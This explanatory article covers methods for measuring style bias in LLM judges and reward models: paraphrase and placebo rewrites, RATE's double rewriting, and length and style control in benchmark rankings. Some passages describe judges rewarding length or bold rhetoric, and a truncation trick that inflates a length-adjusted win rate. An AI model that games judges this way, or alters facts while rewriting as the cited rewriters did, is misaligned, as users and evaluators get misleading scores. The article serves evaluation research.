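A confusing rewrite can make a judge guess more often. This moves the share of times it picks one option over the other towards 50%, even if its preference is unchanged when it can still tell the answers apart.

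The rewriter may also improve one of the texts. When a model rewrites a person's product description, it may add structure or remove an ambiguity. The judge may then stop preferring the model-written one because the person's description has become more useful.

*A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that language models asked to paraphrase a text pull it towards their own style, and that the text's style changes far more than its content. If a model from the judge's own family paraphrases only one of two texts, it may give that text an advantage. Having it paraphrase both texts should roughly cancel the advantage, but the result may hold only for texts in that model's style.

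### Checks that make a result credible

Five checks deal with most of these problems. The studies that people cite most often passed only some of them:

| Check | Both answers in one style (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Two-word swap (Mahbub and Feng) | Judge paraphrases its rival (Mahbub and Feng) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People compared the texts before and after | No, embedding plot only | Yes, for quality | Not reported |
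| Both texts got the same treatment | Yes | No, only the judge's | No, only the rival's |
| Placebo rewrite | No | Partly, through judges of other models' answers | No |
| Several rewriters | No | No | Yes, but each was also the judge |
| Accuracy before and after | Not reported | Yes | Only where the judge's answer was wrong |

People should check whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because models are unreliable at judging this. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 accepted 244 of 250 paraphrases as faithful, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 230 of the same 250. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that models often approve paraphrases so abstract that they resemble riddles.

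Human raters should also compare the versions, since a rewrite can keep every fact and still be easier to read. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for formatting. People preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The human rate suggests that readability explains only a small part of the models' preference. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) also used human evaluation, to confirm that changes in length, sentiment and appeals to authority hadn't measurably altered how good the answers seemed.

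A *placebo rewrite* is made in the same way as the test rewrite but keeps the feature under study. To test whether a judge likes humour, for example, a researcher could have the model that removes the jokes also write a version with different jokes. If both versions lower the preference equally, the cause is the rewording rather than the loss of humour. In *RealMath-Eval*, a placebo would have shown how many of the 72 verdicts improve after a rewording that keeps the student's untidy presentation. Rewriting a text twice to correct an estimate relies on a similar comparison.

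Rewriting the descriptions with several models shows whether the result depends on how one model writes. These models should come from different developers, and preferably not from the judge's model family.

Comparing accuracy before and after the rewrite shows whether removing a preference improved the judgments. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) tested this on models that had to choose among several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. Rewriting all the reasoning in one style maintained or improved accuracy in 9 of 12 settings and raised accuracy overall. This is more useful than a fall in self-preference alone, because a judge that had started guessing could also show less self-preference but would have been less accurate. However, the comparison covers only decisions that a program could read in both conditions, so it would leave out any case where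 the rewrite stopped the model from giving a clear answer.

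## Counterfactual rewriting and the errors it introduces

Rewording a text changes many of its features at once, so a paraphrase test can't show which feature a judge was responding to. In *counterfactual rewriting*, the researcher has a model change one attribute of a text, such as its length or optimism, and leave the rest alone. But a model that removes optimism will often fix a typo or drop a detail too, and these *off-target changes* also affect the score.

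### The effect to estimate

Much of the work on this method concerns *reward models*, which are judges that developers train to score chatbot answers as people would. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a reward model values optimism. For every text, imagine two versions that are identical except that only one is optimistic. The *average treatment effect* is the average difference between their scores:

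effect = average over all texts of (score with the attribute − score without it)

Each text exists in only one version, so nobody can observe this difference directly. A researcher can also average over only the texts that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it, and the results may differ. Adding a warm sentence to a bare specification might make the model much more likely to choose that option, while removing one from a chatty listing might barely affect the choice.

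Comparing texts that happen to be optimistic with texts that aren't gives a biased estimate of optimism's effect if the two groups also differ in other ways that affect the score. Suppose typos lower a review's score by 0.4 points, and 20% of the optimistic reviews contain them, compared with 80% of the others. Typos then lower the optimistic group's average by 0.08 and the other group's by 0.32, so optimism appears to add 0.24 points even if it has no effect on the judge's scores. Collecting more reviews won't remove this error. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find that simple estimates are also biased when a model generates the texts for an experiment, because the attribute being studied is still mixed with other features. They correct for this statistically.

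### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the missing version of a text, with one attribute changed. Because that rewrite will also contain off-target changes, RATE has the model rewrite it again to change the attribute back, then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

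Suppose a text scores 2.0, the attribute is worth 1.0, and any rewrite also fixes typos, which is worth 0.4.

| Version | Has the attribute | Has typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | no | yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | yes | no | 3.4 |
| Second rewrite | no | no | 2.4 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that the attribute is worth 1.4. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value, 3.4 − 2.4 = 1.0, because neither rewrite has typos.

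If the original already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the subtraction runs the other way:

- Original lacks the attribute: effect = score of first rewrite − score of second rewrite
- Original has the attribute: effect = score of second rewrite − score of first rewrite

RATE averages these differences over all the texts.

The errors from single rewrites can average out across a collection. An original with both the attribute and the typos scores 3.0, and removing the attribute gives 2.4, so a single rewrite suggests an effect of 0.6. If the collection has equal numbers of texts with and without the attribute, all with typos, the estimates of 1.4 and 0.6 average to the correct 1.0. The errors stop cancelling when typos are more common in one group, or when the researcher rewrites in only one direction.

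### Two assumptions, and what happens without them

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the off-target changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it. Second, the score must be a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting never alters (such as the topic), and another that depends on the features that rewriting may alter:

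score = part from the attribute and fixed features + part from alterable features

In the proof, the first assumption implies that the second part of the score has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels out of the difference. This leaves only the change in the first part, which under the second assumption would have been the same in the original prose.

The second assumption fails if typos affect the judge's score less once the attribute is present. Suppose fixing them adds 0.4 without the attribute but only 0.1 with it. The first rewrite scores 3.1 and the second 2.4, so RATE gives 0.7. Adding the attribute to the original text, with its typos, would have added 1.0. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1, which is closer. The 0.7 is the attribute's correct value in text without typos, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the judge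 treats untidy human prose, because a model has tidied both texts that RATE compares.

The same problem arises when the outcome is a share of choices. Suppose a shopper's assistant picks a lamp with log-odds of 1.0, and the attribute and tidier prose each add 1.0. On the log-odds scale, RATE correctly gives 1.0. In percentage points, adding the attribute to the original listing would raise the lamp's share from 73% to 88%. But RATE compares two tidy rewrites, between which the share rises only from 88% to 95%, so it would give 7 points instead of 15. Log-odds are therefore the safer scale when the decider makes a choice.

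Breaking the first assumption causes a different error. Suppose the model lengthens a text when it adds the attribute and shortens it when it removes the attribute, and the extra length is worth 0.3. The two rewrites score 3.7 and 2.4, so RATE gives 1.3. A second rewrite cancels changes that stay in the text, such as corrected spelling, but not changes that are made when the attribute is added and reversed when it is removed.

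Removing an attribute can also be harder than adding it. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a study that explains reward models by rewriting answers, GPT-5-mini graded direct rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. Using evidence to guide the edits narrowed the gap, with scores of 9.6 and 9.3. If the second rewrite removes only 80% of an attribute whose effect is 1.0, RATE will estimate the effect as 0.8.

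### Tests on reward models

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they knew the answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be near zero. As they added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

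In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, then raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. As that share rose, the simple comparison estimated a larger and larger effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate barely changed. The researchers also tested helpfulness, which should have a constant positive effect, while making the helpful answers increasingly complex. RATE's estimate was again the steadiest of the three.

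The first test favours RATE because GPT-4o, the rewriting model, fixes typos whichever direction it rewrites in. The paper's scores for individual texts show a wider range of errors. In this table, one reward model scored the film review and another scored the other texts, so the scales differ.

| Text | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
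| Film review full of typos (starts with a vowel) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer about solid-state drives (length) | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Reply about "task rabbit" (positive sentiment) | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | +0.031 | +0.014 |
| Description of a degree (positive sentiment) | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |

The task rabbit reply asked the user what the phrase meant. GPT-4o was supposed to make this question more positive, but answered it instead. The second rewrite also contained an answer, so comparing the two rewrites removes at least some of the gain that came from answering. The degree description is a worse case. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to" in describing what a graduate can do, then changed it back in the second rewrite. Both methods count this reversal of the facts as an effect of sentiment.

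On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. The developers of one of the models they tested had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. Measured with RATE, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

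The individual scores support part of this. Among eight randomly chosen forum answers in the paper's appendix, the average length effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Much of the apparent reward for length was a reward for GPT-4o's tidier writing. But the second rewrite doesn't always restore the original length. The answer about solid-state drives began as a terse list, and after GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened it, the result still spent a full sentence on a point that the original made in four words. If this happens often, RATE is comparing long answers with fairly long ones and may be missing some real length bias.

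Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good counterfactual, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them. They also found that some texts don't have the attribute being rewritten in any meaningful sense. For example, one text was a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether they should be "annoyingly" the same size or "frustratingly" square.

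### Hedges before numbers

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how easily a request to change style can change content. They took claims from scientific papers and paired each with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. One model then rewrote the claims in five ways, from correcting the grammar to adopting a more cautious tone, or inserted a single word. The researchers instructed it not to alter the facts. Eleven other models, all open, then decided whether the evidence supported the claim.

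One claim was that 46.6% of a study's participants were primary school graduates. The cautious version changed the figure to "approximately 46.6%", which a table showing 46.5% would also support. The rewriting model put a hedge just before a number or comparison in 26.3% of the cautious rewrites, and in 22.9% of the claims where it was asked to insert one hedging word.

Four of the study's authors judged whether 282 rewrites had kept the original meaning, without knowing which kind each one was. They said yes in 81.8% of judgments, but often disagreed about which rewrites had failed. One annotator saw a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Where two people judged the same claim, kappa was only 0.25. Kappa can be low because one verdict is much more common than the other, and a measure that allows for this gave 0.71.

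The 81.8% also overstates how reliably the rewriting model preserves meaning, because Wu and colleagues had already removed cautious and single-hedge rewrites with a hedge before a number or comparison. 78% of the remaining cautious rewrites passed. If every cautious rewrite they removed had changed the meaning, only about 58% of all cautious rewrites preserved it.

All eleven models were more likely to accept a claim in its cautious version, by 2 to 6 percentage points with the supporting evidence and 2 to 9 with the refuting evidence. A careful reader should also accept a vaguer claim more readily, so this isn't clearly a mistake. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis for one model without the suspect rewrites, and the shifts hardly changed (from 6.2 to 5.5 points and from 4.5 to 4.4). But their annotators had found that about a fifth of the remaining rewrites changed the meaning of the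 claim, so some of the remaining shift may be legitimate.

Rewriting twice wouldn't solve this problem. A model that adds "approximately" to make a text sound cautious will probably delete it to make the text sound confident, so RATE would count the change of meaning as part of the effect of caution. The alternative is to check each rewrite and discard the bad ones. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate how it combines several judges' verdicts, sets rules in advance for what each kind of rewrite must preserve. For example, its prompt for making a review more concise tells the model to keep "every fact, number, name and claim". Even with such rules, Wu and colleagues' annotators would probably have disagreed about some of the results.

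### Comparing an edit with an ordinary paraphrase

In Wu and colleagues' study, correcting a claim's grammar changed between 3% and 12% of verdicts, depending on the model and the evidence. Experiments that use a targeted edit therefore also need a placebo rewrite, to measure how often verdicts change without that edit.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measure this background sensitivity. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question. The size of the edit also matters. In another experiment, paraphrases that altered 5% of a text flipped 6% of one model's answers about whether a patient could manage at home, while those that altered 60% flipped 14%. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes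 a similar share of the text.

They applied this standard to an earlier study, which had reported that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice. The effect was larger than that of the matched paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. All five tested expressive language, such as exclamations and the word "really", on the smaller of the two models.

The other 115 results don't show that the attributes had no effect. The experiment had only 100 patient descriptions and a strict threshold for significance, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. Most of the tests also didn't account for the direction of the changes. For example, a gender swap and a paraphrase might each flip 15 answers in 100. If 12 of the swap's flips are towards less treatment and 3 towards more, while the paraphrase's flips split about evenly, the gender effect is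 real even though the flip rates are equal.

Yang, Levy and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with very strong statistical evidence. But the models usually gave one answer such a high probability that the larger model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did after a paraphrase. An average of signed differences, like RATE's, can detect such a shift in log-odds because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

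### Opposite rewrites of the same paper

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses signed differences to study models that review scientific papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in two opposite directions on six dimensions. On novelty, for example, one version was more assertive and the other more cautious. Five models then reviewed the papers.

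Both versions are made directly from the original, so the effect of an off-target change that appears in both cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. RATE relies on the same cancellation. The table shows average changes in the overall rating, which has a maximum of 10.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
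| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

For signposting, both versions scored higher than the original, so a study that only added signposts would have overstated their value. Under the standard review prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings, averaged over the six dimensions, by about 0.2 points for GPT-5.5's stronger versions and by 0.36 for the weaker ones. It seems to have penalized something about the rewrites in general while still mildly preferring the confident ones. A study that tested only the stronger versions would have made the model appear to dislike confident writing.

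The three largest effects also come from the dimensions closest to the substance of a paper's claims. Broadening a paper's stated scope changes its claim, even if the experiments are the same, and a reviewer may reasonably value a narrower claim less. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods and findings, but deliberately didn't require each sentence to keep its meaning. Their automatic checks covered items such as citations, equations and code. Language complexity, the dimension most purely about wording, had almost no effect. This reflects fairly well on the reviewers, but the large effects are still a concern if an author can gain half a point by describing the same results more boldly.

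The estimates also depend on which model does the rewriting. Averaged over both review prompts, the difference for favourable comparisons was 0.41 points with GPT-5.5's rewrites and 0.77 with Opus 4.8's. Both models had the same instruction but evidently added different amounts of emphasis, so the effect of emphasising the evidence has no single value unless the amount of emphasis is specified. A stricter review prompt, which told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment, didn't solve the problem either. It lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average, but the difference for favourable comparisons was larger under it (0.72) than under the standard prompt (0.46).

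Li and colleagues also report that papers a model initially rated low tended to get higher ratings after rewriting, and papers it rated high tended to get lower ones. Some of this is probably regression to the mean. A model's ratings are partly random, so papers selected for an unusually low rating will tend to get a higher one next time, even without rewriting. The pattern appears for both stronger and weaker versions but not when the papers are grouped by human ratings, which fits this explanation. It doesn't affect the differences in the table, because both versions share the same original.

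### Thirty ways to write one abstract

Two opposite versions of a text show whether a judge responds to rhetoric, but not how rhetorical the original was. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) built a scale for this in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*. They extracted the methods, experiments and results from a paper and had a model write 30 abstracts from them, each in the style of a different persona, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or the AI researcher Yann LeCun. GPT-4o compared abstracts in pairs and chose the one that made stronger claims. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each persona, and the original abstract was scored by comparing it with all 30.

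The 31 abstracts all describe the same work, so a paper with excellent results doesn't automatically get a high score for describing them as excellent. The majority vote of human annotators matched GPT-4o's judgment on 88.4% of 69 comparisons. Splitting the personas into two random groups of 15 gave similar rankings of the papers, with an average correlation of 0.89.

Qiu and colleagues scored 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 for rhetorical strength, with scores running from about −5 to 5. The scores had essentially no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015). After adjusting for those ratings, the year and the subfield, each extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 25 more citations. Each extra point of reviewer rating was associated with about 89 more.

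Using the personas holds content fixed when measuring style, but the link between style and citations is still a correlation across existing papers. Authors may write more boldly when they have an idea that will catch on, and reviewers' ratings only partly reflect whether it will. The lack of a link between style and reviewers' ratings also doesn't prove that people resist rhetoric better than Li and colleagues' models do, because Li and colleagues changed whole papers, while Qiu and colleagues measured only abstracts. To compare people with models, researchers would have to give both the same rewritten papers.

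The personas also provide more evidence that it is easier to make text bolder than more restrained. Qiu and colleagues found it much harder to get restrained abstracts from the model than bold ones, and two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the papers' authors had. This imbalance is likely to cause problems for any method that depends on removing rhetoric as thoroughly as it adds it.

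### Training a judge on rewrites

Researchers can also use rewrites to teach a judge what to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start with ordinary training data, where each question has a better and a worse answer. A model lists the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

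The reward model also has to learn which differences don't matter. It can be trained on paraphrases labelled as ties, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. In their main method, which needs no further rewriting, they take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question so that both are equally useless, and label the pair a tie. If one answer is longer or better formatted, the reward model learns that this alone doesn't make it better.

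The training penalty for a tied pair depends on d, the difference between the two scores:

tie penalty = −½ × [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability. The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The next table gives RewardBench results for the version of the reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data.

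| Type of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Srivastava and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

The gains are mostly in safety and reasoning, and they depend on the underlying model. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average was only 1.1 points above RRM's, and accuracy on difficult chat questions was 3.1 points lower.

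A second test applies 23 changes that are supposed to preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text. The new Gemma 2 9B model beat RRM on 21 of them, but most of this advantage seems to come from being a better judge in general. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower under these changes than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so the training made the model only slightly less sensitive to presentation.

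### How much an attribute matters, and how much it should

Srivastava and colleagues had to decide which attributes count as quality before training, and they used a language model to decide. The estimation methods do not settle which attributes count as quality. Yang, Levy and colleagues say their framework measures "sensitivity, not appropriateness". If RATE shows that a judge scores cautious claims 0.5 points lower, the judge may be penalizing honesty, or it may have correctly learned that authors hedge when their evidence is weak.

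As with source labels, answering that question requires a benchmark from outside the judge. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025) uses companies' later earnings. Matera trained one model to predict analysts' forecasts from what executives say when they announce their company's results, and another to predict the company's later earnings from the same speeches. A language model then rewrote the speeches to change one attribute while keeping the figures, and Matera measured how far each prediction moved.

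Adding uncertainty to a speech lowered the predicted value of analysts' earnings forecast by 0.09% of the share price, but lowered predicted earnings by 0.41%. By this measure, analysts gave too little weight to uncertain language and too much to optimistic language.

Rewriting a speech can't change what a company later earns, so the second figure measures what the wording indicates about earnings rather than its effect on them. That figure also depends on how well a model trained on real speeches handles artificial ones. For a shopping assistant, the equivalent benchmark would be how well a listing's style predicts whether buyers keep the lamp.

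## Statistical adjustment for style in recorded comparisons

Rewriting experiments need a judge who will read new texts. People who vote on public chatbot rankings have usually left by the time anyone analyses their votes, so researchers can't show them a plainer version of the answer they chose. Researchers can still measure the style of each recorded answer and estimate how much it contributed to the result. This analysis is *observational* because researchers don't control the style of the answers, so differences in style may come with differences in content.

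### Predicting a model judge's verdict at equal length

The AlpacaEval benchmark has a model judge compare each chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo served as both judge and baseline. The judge tended to favour longer answers, which gave developers an easy way to raise their scores. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what each chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

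log( p / (1 − p) ) = model gap + length weight × tanh(d) + request term

p is the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer, and d is how much longer that answer is than the baseline's, in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and even the largest counts as no more than 1. The request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues calculated the adjusted win rate by setting d to zero and averaging the predictions over all requests.

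Suppose a chatbot's answers are one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, its length weight is 0.8 and its model gap is −0.6. Without the request term, its log-odds of winning are −0.6 − 0.8 × 0.76, or about −1.2, which is a win rate of 23%. At equal length, the log-odds would be −0.6, a win rate of 35%.

Some real changes were larger. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral with answers 28% longer than the baseline's dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

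Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could still raise its score by writing more. They told several chatbots either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Chatbot | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
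| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

In log-odds, the adjustment removed nearly all of Mixtral's gain from adding detail, but only about 42% of the gain for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. The remaining gain could come from length bias that the regression missed, or from the detailed answers being better.

The main evidence that the adjustment improves the scores is that they agree better with human votes. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). For 20 of the strongest chatbots, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.91, about the same as for an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Human votes also tend to go to longer answers, so the better agreement suggests that the judge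 had favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't show that length should get no credit.

AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest. Its last official results date from 27 December 2024 and include no frontier models from 2026, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. Its leaderboard shows the adjusted win rate beside the raw one and still uses the GPT-4 Turbo preview as judge and baseline. But developers still adjust for length. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark with a model judge, has a built-in option to account for length when it turns verdicts into scores, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports results with and without that option.

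### Adding style to a ranking of human votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, type a request, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength score for each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four features of the answers to the formula:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = strength of A − strength of B + w₁ × length + w₂ × lists + w₃ × headings + w₄ × bold

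Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the total makes 40 words against 20 a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 a small one (0.02). The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. LMSYS fitted it with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
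| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

If two equally strong chatbots gave answers with the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. Leaving length out of the regression makes lists seem more than three times as important, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

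The rankings also depended on which features LMSYS included. Several chatbots can share a rank in this table.

| Chatbot | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In 2026, Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, but its web development, image and video leaderboards only without it. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would rank models without style control by default, because style affected votes differently there. Other rankings have adopted similar adjustments, including one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) that also adjusts for how long each answer took to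 load.

### When longer answers are also more complete

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 82% of the time, a lead of 1.5 in log-odds. A's answers are 200 words longer, and each extra 100 words raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.5. The regression attributes 1.0 of A's lead to length and leaves 0.5, so it predicts that A would win 62% of the time at equal length. Whether that is A's real merit depends on why longer answers win:

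| | Extra words add useful points | Extra words are padding that voters like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's lead from being more accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's lead from writing 200 more words | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A's lead in the votes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A's lead after adjusting for length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A's real lead on merit | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The adjustment gives the right answer if the extra words are padding, but it removes two-thirds of A's real merit if they add useful points. The votes and lengths are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them alone can show which is true. If half of the length effect comes from useful points, the real lead is 1.0, and both the raw and adjusted figures are wrong. The regression on cover-letter features had the same weakness, because similarity to the job advertisement was partly a sign of relevant experience.

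Even when each chatbot has its own strength score, the estimated effect of length can include some of the value of the content. The score captures only what a chatbot does in every answer, so it doesn't account for a chatbot writing more on requests where it has more to say.

Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit the problem. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because nearly all the bad answers were very short, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large length weights, which lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

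Leaving a style feature out of the adjustment causes a different error. Suppose A also bolds a phrase in every answer, B never does, and voters reward this by 0.4 although it adds nothing useful. A's lead in the votes rises to 1.9, and its lead after adjusting for length rises to 0.9. The extra 0.4 stays in A's strength score and can be mistaken for better content.

Adding a term for bold to the regression might remove the effect of bold from the comparison between chatbots A and B. But the term's weight can't be estimated from battles between A and B, because A's answers always have bold and B's never do. It has to be estimated from chatbots that use bold only some of the time. The regression then assumes that voters reward bold in A's answers as much as in those chatbots' answers.

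### Why more features don't solve the problem

Controlling for more style features removes more of the effect of style from the strength scores, but any of these features may also reflect the substance of an answer. Arena extended style control to emoji and to the tone of each answer, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users ask for abuse, with requests such as "Roast me". In those cases, adjusting for tone takes away credit for doing what the user asked.

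Citations raise the same difficulty. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks chatbots by clinicians' votes, treats the presence of citations as a style feature. But a clinician can use a citation to check a claim, so it is often sensible to prefer an answer that has one.

The features also overlap, so each weight depends on what else is in the regression. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena and applies style control by default. Their regression covers 116 chatbots. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

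| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, but that hardly affects the result for bold. Adjusting for another feature could lower the 11% again, so it isn't necessarily the true effect of bold.

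Overlap can even produce weights that seem to contradict each other. In the full regression, a higher share of distinct words in the whole answer goes with 26% lower odds of winning, while a higher share within stretches of 50 words goes with 17% higher odds. The share for a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, so its weight is hard to separate from the effect of length. The two weights therefore probably don't show that voters both like and dislike a varied vocabulary.

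A single weight for each feature can also hide differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests but 6% lower odds on writing requests. These figures are tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated. The pattern makes sense, though, since code blocks separate code from explanation, which is useful to a programmer but not to someone who asked for a poem.

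The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On the live site, which uses a different set of votes, turning on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. These changes aren't independent evidence that the adjustment works, even for someone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes. For 38 chatbots on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the index's rank correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the ranking adjusted for everything. These differences could all be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it provides little evidence about the largest moves. Still, it gives no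 sign that adjusting for more aspects of style brings the ranking closer to ability.

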